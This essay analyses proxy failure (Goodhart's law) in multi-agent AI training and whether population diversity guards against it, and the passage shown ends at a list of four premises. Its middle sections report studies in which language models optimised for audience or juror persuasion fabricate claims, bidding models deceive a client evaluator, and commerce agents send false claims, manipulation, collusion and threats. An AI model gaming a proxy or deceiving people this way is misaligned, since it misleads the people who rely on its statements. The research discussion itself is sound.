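# Proxy failure in multi-agent learning and whether population diversity protects against it

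## Proxies, true objectives and the terms of multi-agent learning

Machine learning works by optimisation, which means changing a system, or picking among several, to raise a score. The score is rarely what the designer wants. Someone who wants a strong chess program trains it to win against whatever opponents are available, and someone who wants helpful answers from a language model may train it on the ratings of a second model that imitates human judges. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it during training. A *proxy* is the measurable score that training raises instead. *Proxy failure* occurs when optimising the proxy makes it diverge from the true objective.

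In multi-agent learning, several learning programs (agents) train together as opponents or partners. The proxy is often a score that one agent earns against or alongside the others, so it changes as they change. Researchers often train a whole population of agents, and some argue that a diverse population guards against proxy failure because its members are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way. Assessing that argument requires terms from game theory and from the literature on measures that fail.

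The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Regulators, goals, agents and proxies

The pattern Goodhart saw in central banking also appears in schools, brains and mating displays. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, collect cases from these areas and describe them in four terms. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, and the goal is the state of affairs it seeks to establish. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and the proxy is the output or property of the agents on which the reward or selection depends. In Hanoi in 1902,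 the French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal) and paid residents (the agents) one cent for every rat tail (the proxy). Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats running about the city, and some residents had started to breed rats for the bounty.

John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators reward a proxy rather than the goal itself. Regulators often cannot observe the goal (a continuous census of Hanoi's rats was not feasible), they cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward, and they need a single scale for ranking options in order to choose consistently.

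Nobody has to cheat for a proxy to fail. In the AI cases that John and colleagues list, the agents are candidate strategies and the regulator is the AI architecture. A procedure that does nothing but keep the higher-scoring of two strategies will sooner or later find the ones that raise the score most cheaply, whatever they do to the goal. (From here on "agent" has its ordinary machine-learning sense, a program that acts in some environment, and "true objective" replaces "goal".)

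Their central claim is that optimising an imperfect proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from the true objective. This requires that feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents, and that the system is complex enough to contain ways of scoring well on the proxy that bypass the true objective. They acknowledge that the link to complexity is a hypothesis that has not been rigorously tested. The pressure does not always lead to failure, because other things can limit it. Some proxies have a causal tie to the true objective that agents cannot fake. Others inflate without losing information, as when every candidate's score rises but the ranking stays the same. A higher level of selection can also constrain the regulator. For example, a firm goes bankrupt if its sales department games the revenue figures badly enough, so managers have a reason to check them. The question about diverse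 populations is whether diversity also limits this pressure.

### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Regressional* failure occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the true objective, so that selecting for high scores selects for noise as well as merit. The top scorer is therefore usually worse than you would expect from its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone.

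*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and true objective no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) trained only on data in which longer answers were better. It keeps giving longer answers higher scores, even at lengths where the extra words add nothing.

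*Causal* failure occurs when an intervention changes the proxy but not the true objective. For example, a teacher who alters the mark sheet raises pupils' marks without increasing their knowledge.

*Adversarial* failure requires another agent that has its own aims and reacts to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm cobras for the bounty. Because this is the only variant that requires a second agent by definition, it is the natural starting point for studying failures among several learners.

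The variants often occur together. Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, but it's the mildest variant, and a small calculation shows how mild it is.

### The best of 100

Suppose 100 candidates each have a true value (how well they do on the true objective) drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody can see these values. The designer sees a proxy score for each candidate, which is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

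The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average 2.51 above the mean. The winner's expected proxy score is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. To get its expected true value, take the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove for this case. With both means at zero it reads

expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

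With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true value is about 1.77. The other 1.77 is luck.

Selection did help, since a random pick has an expected true value of 0 and even a designer who could read the true values directly would expect only 2.51. Selecting from more candidates helps further. With 10,000 candidates, the expected score rises to 5.45 and the expected true value to 2.72, so the true value increases even though the gap between it and the score widens. A noisier proxy raises the winner's expected score but lowers its expected true value. If the error has four times the variance, the best of 100 has an expected score of 5.61 and an expected true value of 1.12.

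Under normal errors, regressional failure therefore makes the true objective improve less than the proxy suggests, and a designer who knows the variances can correct for it. It cannot explain a true objective that falls as the proxy rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw such a fall when they optimised language models against a reward model and used a separate "gold" model to stand in for the true objective. They attributed most of it to extremal failure. Their formula is also consistent with errors that are not normally distributed, which could also explain the fall.

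### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, that probability multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, the most likely reason is that one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, the top-ranked candidate probably ranks first because of an extreme error.

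El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what follows for several tail shapes. In most of their cases the true value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the designer keeps only candidates whose proxy score clears some bar. Compare the best possible candidate (true value 1) with the worst (true value 0). To clear a bar of 10, the best needs an error of at least 9 and the worst an error of at least 10. How much likelier is the best to get through? That depends on the tail, as a direct calculation shows:

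| Distribution of the error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 4 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 7 times | 43 times | about 15,000 times |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law, exponent 3.5 | 5.7 times | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |

When errors are normally distributed, a stricter bar favours good candidates more and more. When errors are exponential, good candidates' advantage stays fixed as the bar rises, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value rises to a plateau. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a fixed power of x. When errors follow a power law, the advantage disappears as the bar rises. The expected true value first climbs, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to 0.5, the average of the unselected pool.

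During the decline, proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the candidates who pass the cutoff. This happens because, when errors follow a power law, those above a given size exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to that size. Candidates with low true value need larger errors to pass, so they tend to exceed the cutoff by more and are overrepresented at the top of the proxy ranking.

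El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from this for errors with thick tails. If the proxy and the true objective have a correlation of 0.9 in the general pool, selecting more strictly than about the top half may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. These figures assume that the true values have a thinner tail than the errors. Where the true values have the thicker tail, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top.

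In the power-law case above, selection ends up useless because the true value falls back to the pool's average, but no lower. Selection does real harm only if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, but has a thicker tail for worse ones. As selection gets stricter, it picks worse candidates, and their expected true value falls without limit.

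Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence in general and classify the outcomes by what happens to the true objective under extreme selection. In the benign form, the proxy loses its correlation with the true value among top scorers, but the true value still goes to its maximum, as in the best-of-100 example. In the weak form the expected true value stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. (The 2024 paper used "weak" for a correlation that vanishes and "strong" for one that turns negative, so its power-law case is strong in the old sense and weak in the new one.) In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, large errors go with small true values, and the true value collapses faster when the error has a lighter tail. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both how heavy the tail is and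 which candidates have the large errors, and the latter is usually unknown for a real training proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi also call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice.

### Rise and fall in reinforcement learning

Picking from a fixed pool is the simplest kind of optimisation, but most multi-agent systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical *reward* for what it does. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with less weight on later rewards.

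Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true objective rises and then falls in this setting. They generated small artificial environments, including square grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then computed policies under increasing *optimisation pressure*, a setting that moves the policy from random behaviour to the best possible behaviour under the proxy, and scored every policy by the true reward.

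Their measure, the *normalised drop height*, is the highest true return at any level of optimisation pressure minus the true return at full pressure, with returns scaled from 0 (the worst policy) to 1 (the best). A value above zero means that optimising past the peak lowered the true return, which happened in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The experiments used randomly generated toy problems, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real training runs go wrong. It also excludes cases where a proxy raises the true return to a mediocre level and leaves it there, because the drop height is then zero.

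The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Together, these points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Expected return is a linear function on this solid, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and training amounts to moving as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

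A walk on a map shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the proxy gives 3 points for every kilometre east and 1 for every kilometre north, while the true reward gives 3 for east and subtracts 1 for north. The directions that raise the two scores fastest are only 37 degrees apart. Starting from the origin, the walker heads mostly east and a little north, and both scores rise. A wall stands three kilometres to the east, and the walker reaches it one kilometre north of the start, with 10 proxy points and 8 true ones. The walker can now earn more proxy points only by going north along the wall. If the wall ends three kilometres further on, the walker finishes there with 13 proxy points and 5 true ones.

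Away from the faces of the polytope, optimizing a proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward also increases the true reward. At a face, optimization can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the face, and following that part may reduce the true reward. Such reversals come late because the path meets more faces as optimization pressure increases. They are rarer when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

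Given an upper bound on the angle, training can therefore be stopped in time. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that halts it once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below a threshold. On the map, the walker earns about 3.2 points per kilometre before the wall and 1 along it. With a bound of 37 degrees the threshold is 1.9, so the rule stops the walk at the wall. In their experiments the rule prevented every reversal, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. These losses arise because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including the many for which further training would have done no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports holding back. It finds that however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit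 still improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. For a sufficiently capable agent, its proofs imply catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

### Terms from game theory

In all of these models, the proxy stays fixed while the agent changes. In a game, an agent's score depends on what the other players do, and describing this requires a few more terms. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them. Let a win count +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. What one player gains the other loses, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A strategy is a rule for playing, possibly a random one, and a learning agent's strategy is its policy.

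Against a player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Paper is the *best response*, the strategy that scores highest against a given strategy or mixture of strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players throw each option a third of the time and average 0.

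*Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy than against equilibrium play. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who throws each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

*Self-play* means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. It needs no outside opponents, but the resulting score is hard to interpret. In a symmetric zero-sum game, any strategy averages exactly 0 against its own copy, however good or bad it is. A *population* is a set of agents or strategies that the designer keeps and trains or selects together. Its exploitability depends on how its members are mixed as well as on who they are. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws the same move has an exploitability of 1. But a population of three such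 players, one for each move, has an exploitability of 0 if one of them is chosen at random before every round, with equal chances.

For a designer who wants play that no opponent can beat, the true objective in a zero-sum game is low exploitability. Anyone can calculate exploitability by hand in rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go. Researchers instead train an opponent to look for one, and its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Training mostly uses a proxy that is easier to compute, the win rate against the available opponents. Always throwing rock wins every round against a population of scissors players, yet it has the highest exploitability the game allows.

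## How a proxy fails when several agents learn together

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock scores +1 a round against an opponent who always throws scissors. If the opponent learns to throw paper, the player scores −1 a round without having changed strategy. The score is a *relative* proxy, because it measures an agent against whichever other agents are training. A win rate may rise because the agent has improved or because its opponents have got worse, and it may stay flat while both sides improve.

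Other learners can make a proxy diverge from the true objective in two more ways. The proxy may be *partial*, covering only some of what an agent affects, or other agents may *manipulate* the proxy, or the evaluator behind it, for their own ends.

A proxy often captures only part of the goal even for a single agent, but selection among competitors can widen the gap between proxy and goal even when no agent is looking for that gap. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of one language model that differed only in their standing instructions. Each copy earned 100 units for submitting any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for every token (word fragment) it wrote. They replaced copies that went bankrupt with altered versions of the most profitable ones. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens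 to 160 and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10. When the market fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent.

The copies never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so none could have been gaming it. Accuracy fell because copies that wrote out more working also got more answers right, and the market selected against those copies. Profit was a partial proxy for accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues note the resemblance to Goodhart's law, but point out that they never specified a reward function for an agent to exploit.

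Manipulation is easiest when the evaluator sees only what the agents choose to show it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Another model played the client and picked a winner from the public statements, without seeing the private profiles that listed each bidder's real abilities. After a session, a bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. In the version that allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after the rewrite, and its false claims became more frequent. Deception was already common before the rewrite, with every model making a false claim in at least 84 per cent of its single-turn bids even when the instructions did not mention deception. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives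 cannot displace once it is common, but their bidders revised their instructions only once, which is too little to show stability.

### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts multi-agent failures into five modes. In this framework, each agent has a goal and a metric that imperfectly represents it. An agent fails when it could have done well but harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. These goals are the agents' own, so they match the true objective only when each agent's designer wants the same thing as the agent.

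*Accidental steering* occurs when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so trigger an ordinary single-agent failure. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent raises its own quantity, and the total benefits everyone until it passes a threshold, then harms everyone. Suppose three agents face a threshold of 10. At 3 units each, the total is 9 and everyone gains 9. If each adds one more unit, each agent's own metric rises from 3 to 4, but the total reaches 12 and everyone loses 12. Fishing fleets that each watch only their local waters can destroy a fish population this way. Even simple agents can produce runaway effects, as when two basic pricing programs on Amazon drove each other's price for an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

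*Coordination failure* occurs when agents clash although their goals are compatible. In the model of this failure, agents bid for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Suppose two laboratories have 10 units of money each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left to use it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. Scientists face the same problem when they spend their effort on winning grants instead of doing research.

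*Adversarial misalignment* occurs when an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the system. For example, a chess program may learn to choose the openings that its opponent plays worst. In another toy model, the opponent knows which cases the victim measures most noisily and steers the victim towards those cases. As in the best-of-100 example, the case the victim picks then scores higher but is worth less, because the measurements are noisier.

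*Input spoofing and filtering* occurs when an opponent plants false evidence in the data the victim learns from, or hides true evidence. For example, a seller can manipulate a rating system by posting fake reviews or by discouraging dissatisfied customers from posting. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market with a growing share of fake sellers and reports that language-model agents failed to regulate themselves in it.

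*Goal co-option* occurs when an opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can therefore change the victim's reward function, training labels or output. Manheim gives the example of an attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier, in which flipping a limited number of training labels severely damaged performance.

The boundaries between these modes are loose. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim counted the exploitation of quirks in a victim's goal as goal co-option, but the published version classes it as adversarial misalignment. He calls the published list conceptually complete but acknowledges that most of its examples involve two parties. He also leaves out feedback loops in which a system's output helps validate the system, as when a crime forecast sends more police to an area and they then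 find more crime. He thinks such loops are especially likely in self-play, one of the most common ways of training several agents.

Manheim traces all five modes to models that do not fully account for other agents' behaviour. He has since remarked that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or failed coordination. This is mostly right for the agent that suffers the failure. If the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, they are part of that agent's environment, and its proxy fails through one of the four single-agent variants. In the threshold model, this is the extremal variant, because the relationship between metric and goal reverses once the total passes 10.

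The reduction is a poor guide to remedies, though. An agent on its own can avoid extremal failure by stopping early, but with several agents only a limit on the whole group helps. In the threshold model, an agent that stops at 3 units still loses if the other two go on to 4, because the total is then 11. A designer can correct for random errors of known size, but an opponent can adapt and look for errors that the correction misses. Goal co-option fits the reduction worst. An attacker who rewrites a reward function does damage however gently the victim optimises it, so this mode is closer to a security breach than to a failure of optimisation.

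### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when training rewards a language model for winning over an audience. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

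For each training item, the model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different character descriptions, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The audience's preference was the proxy. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

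Training raised the win rate modestly. In head-to-head tests against the untrained model, where 50 per cent is a tie, models trained with text feedback won 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of the choices, and those trained with rejection fine-tuning won 50.1 to 56.3 per cent. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check every message for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

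| Content flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
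| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training.

The abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. Its largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts to about 49 out of 1,024. Two of its other comparisons combine results from different training runs. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama after text feedback. The election comparison pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The 14.0 per cent rise is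 also unreliable, because in two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, the flagged share was 2.54 per cent both before and after training.

The categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means a number or other quantitative claim that is not in the source. In El and Zou's example, the source reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. "Populism" means charged language such as "take back", which need not be false. Human labels agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, but El and Zou compared only 20 messages per category, too few to estimate GPT-4o's error rate precisely. That error rate matters most for misrepresentation and unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of messages.

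El and Zou also repeated the training with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Training again increased audience preference, but its effect on harms varied. On average across both models and both training methods, populism rose by 19.3 per cent and misrepresentation by 18.0 per cent relative to the untrained models, disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method and rose by 77.4 per cent in the other.

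In a test of Llama's sales pitches, real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to its result with the simulated audience. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but the test wasn't designed to show whether they notice or punish false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge, which might reduce the reward for fabrication.

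The experiment involved less competition than the paper's title suggests. The two competing messages in training came from the same model, the audience never learned from experience, and no rival adapted to the model's new style. The results therefore mainly support the partial-proxy mechanism, in which a simulated reader chooses between two messages based on their appeal, regardless of whether their claims match the source.

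### Fabrication without a rival

A later experiment indicates that a proxy can fail without a rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a single language model to play the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court. A second model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims with no basis in it.

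When the juror started at a 10 per cent probability of conviction, training increased the average shift in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts, but so were some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, and the reward did not distinguish between the honest and dishonest ones.

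Some of the fabrication looks more like a loss of accuracy than lying, since a model can only lie about a claim it recognises as false. When Wei and colleagues asked models from different stages of training whether particular fabricated claims were true, models from later stages accepted more of them.

Actual rivals may still influence one another's honesty. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between language models running competing vending-machine businesses over a simulated year. The models were told to run the business profitably and given no rules about conduct. The researchers classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as containing false factual claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The odds that a model's next email to a rival was of this kind were 1.65 times as high if the last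 five emails included such an email from that rival. Li and colleagues do not claim that one email caused the other. The simulation did not train the models on profit, so the figures do not measure the effect of optimisation, but they show that a model can produce a fair amount of dishonest communication before competitive training begins.

### Poor equilibria and changing opponents

Several learners can also reach a bad result when nothing is wrong with the proxy. A test for telling the cases apart follows from the definition of proxy failure, though it is not Manheim's. The test involves stating whose true objective is at stake, then imagining the same agents trained by the same method on that objective instead of the proxy. The bad result is a proxy failure if it would disappear under this change and if optimising the proxy caused it.

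Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and gives each 4 points. A hare gives 3 points to whoever hunts it, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. The designer wants the highest total. If both hunters have learned to hunt hares, the total is 6, when 8 is possible. Rewarding each hunter with the total instead of its own catch doesn't fix this. If one of them switches to stag alone, the total drops to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. The failure comes from *equilibrium selection*, meaning which of several equilibria the learners reach, and not from the proxy.

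By the same test, part of Manheim's coordination failure is not proxy failure. In one variant of his bidding model, all agents have the same reward function but still waste money on bids because they do not coordinate, and there is no better objective to give them. A social dilemma, in which each agent gains by making the group worse off, can count as proxy failure, because rewarding every agent with the group's total removes that incentive.

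Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on whose objective the test uses. *Agent Bazaar* also simulates five firms that sell the same good to customers who buy from the cheapest firm they can see. It tests whether the firms can keep prices above cost without coordinating, and the language models running them failed to do so. A price war is a poor equilibrium for owners who want profit and reward their models with profit, but it may not be a failure for customers who want low prices.

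*Non-stationarity* means that the environment changes while an agent is learning, which is normal when several agents learn together. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors learns to throw only paper, because its opponent throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. It earns 0.25 a round. The opponent then switches to throwing scissors half the time, and the agent loses 0.25 a round. If the designer wanted only to beat this opponent, the score and the true objective were the same throughout, so the loss comes from an outdated policy rather than a faulty proxy. The remedy is to keep learning.

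If the designer wanted play that no opponent can beat, the proxy failed before the opponent changed, and the change only revealed the failure. As the agent moved to throwing only paper, its average score rose from 0 to 0.25, but its exploitability also rose, from 0 to 1. Training the agent to minimize exploitability would have kept it at the mixed strategy.

El and Zou describe their result as a trade-off between competitive success and alignment. Whether it is also a proxy failure depends on the objective. For a seller who cares only about sales, the training worked, and the harm falls on misled customers, which economists would call a market failure. For a designer who wants messages to be both persuasive and accurate, audience preference is a proxy, and the added fabrications are a proxy failure if rewarding accuracy would prevent them. Results from Wei and colleagues partly support that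 condition. Their best compromises between persuasion and honesty combined reward penalties for misaligned tactics with guidance on acceptable ones, and worked better than any single measure.

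## What diversity means and why it is said to protect

In the training and selection experiments described so far, a single payment rule, client, simulated audience or juror decided what counted as success. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) recommend diversity instead, arguing that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the harm from proxy failure at every scale from molecules to societies. Their paper, a short commentary on the survey by John and colleagues, reviews examples but adds no experiment or model.

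Kurth-Nelson and colleagues use the brain as their main example. John and colleagues had treated its decision-making systems as proxies for evolutionary fitness, and noted that these proxies fail in cases such as addiction and overeating. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues stress that there are many of these proxies. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus drive feeding, drinking and mating, and the striatum arbitrates when they conflict. People also form new goals when old ones are frustrated. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but a balance of goals approximates fitness better than any one goal pursued to excess. On this account, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

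They also argue that agents need periods of separation to renew their diversity. They cite research in which too much communication made human groups less diverse and worse at their tasks, and other research in which groups did better when members worked alone before combining their solutions. Sexual reproduction similarly favours genes that work in many combinations, because any particular combination may be broken up in the next reshuffling. They conclude that AI systems with different objectives and ways of operating should exist side by side.

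The brain and the genome show that diverse systems can work well, but not how a uniform system would have done under the same pressure. The case for separation also depends on how the agents differ. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations of problem solvers who could communicate only with their neighbours. When the solvers differed in knowledge, grouping similar ones worked best in the long run because it kept the network as a whole diverse. When they differed in ability, mixing them worked best at every time scale.

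### Whether many proxies add up to one

In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues reply to their commentators and defend their earlier claim that consistent choice needs a single scale. If a system ranks A above B and B above C, and never C above A, then one scale reproduces the ranking, however many measures went into it. A combination of ten proxies is therefore still a proxy, and optimisation can still make it fail.

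They concede that combining proxies can reduce the risk of failure or delay it, because the weaknesses of one may offset those of another. They also concede that their argument covers only consistent systems. A person's choices may not follow a single scale if, for example, the need for fluids ranks foods one way and the need for carbohydrates ranks them another. They cite reinforcement learning experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents with several parallel proxies, which could conflict, explored more and coped better with changing environments.

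Braganza and colleagues suggest two ways to keep proxies from merging. A designer could change the proxy often enough that agents don't learn to game it, but not so often that they can't improve on it. Or the designer could divide the agents into partly isolated teams, each with its own proxy.

Both suggestions have limits. An agent that trains through many rounds of a predictable rotation can learn to raise the average of all the proxies, which is itself a single score. A designer who has several teams but wants to deploy only one agent still has to choose among them, and any consistent rule for choosing ranks them on a single scale again.

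### Strategy diversity and proxy diversity

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues write of a "pool of agents" and a "population of proxies" as if they were the same. *Strategy diversity* means differences in how agents behave, whatever they are scored on. *Proxy diversity* means differences in what agents are scored on, or in who scores them. The brain's competing goals are an example of proxy diversity. The commentary's example from game-playing AI, a rock-paper-scissors population that collapses onto one move, concerns strategy diversity, because all the agents share the aim of winning.

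A population can have diverse models without diverse rewards, or the reverse. Suppose a company trains ten models to write sales pitches in ten different styles, but rewards them all based on the preferences of the same simulated audience. If that audience favours invented figures, all ten models will tend to learn to invent them. The company could instead start with ten identical models and train each under a different reviewer.

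Strategy diversity and proxy diversity are linked when agents score one another. In a competitive game, an agent's win rate against ten opponents is the average of ten scores, one per opponent. If the opponents play differently, those scores have different weaknesses, so diverse strategies among the opponents give the agent diverse proxies. This link disappears when the score comes from outside, as with a reward model, because the other agents' behaviour doesn't change the score a given answer receives.

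A more recent version of the argument also combines the two. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose training populations of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) that differ in capabilities, objectives or preferences. They expect this to prevent overfitting to a particular partner or reward model, but they did not test it. Partners that behave differently address the first kind of overfitting, but the second calls for other reward models.

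### Measuring strategy diversity

Researchers measure strategy diversity in four main ways. The simplest is to compare *action distributions*, the probabilities that two agents give to each action in the same situation. An agent that always goes left and one that always goes right are as different as possible by this measure.

Another measure is the *entropy of the average policy*. Entropy is a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For N agents with policies π₁ to π_N in some situation, the average policy gives each action a the probability π̄(a) = (π₁(a) + … + π_N(a))/N, and its entropy is

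H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) log₂ π̄(a).

For the always-left and always-right agents, the average policy is half left and half right, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. But two identical agents that each toss a coin also give 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies removes the randomness within each policy, leaving 1 bit for the first pair and 0 for the coin-tossers. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is one way to compare action distributions.

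*Determinant-based* measures represent each agent as a vector, such as its action probabilities, and compute the volume that the vectors span. The always-left and always-right agents span an area of 1. Two agents that go left with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 span an area of 0.1. In a larger population, one exact duplicate reduces the volume to zero, even though the average difference between pairs may hardly change.

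The *spread of payoffs* compares agents by their results instead of their actions, typically by their scores against a common set of opponents. It leaves out differences that do not affect the result, such as how two chess programs move their pieces in a lost position. It can also leave out differences that would matter against an opponent outside the set.

These measures do not capture proxy diversity. To measure that, a designer has to compare the errors that different proxies make on the same cases, which requires knowing the true value for at least some of those cases.

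### The argument in four premises

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step. Rebuilt as an argument, it needs four premises:

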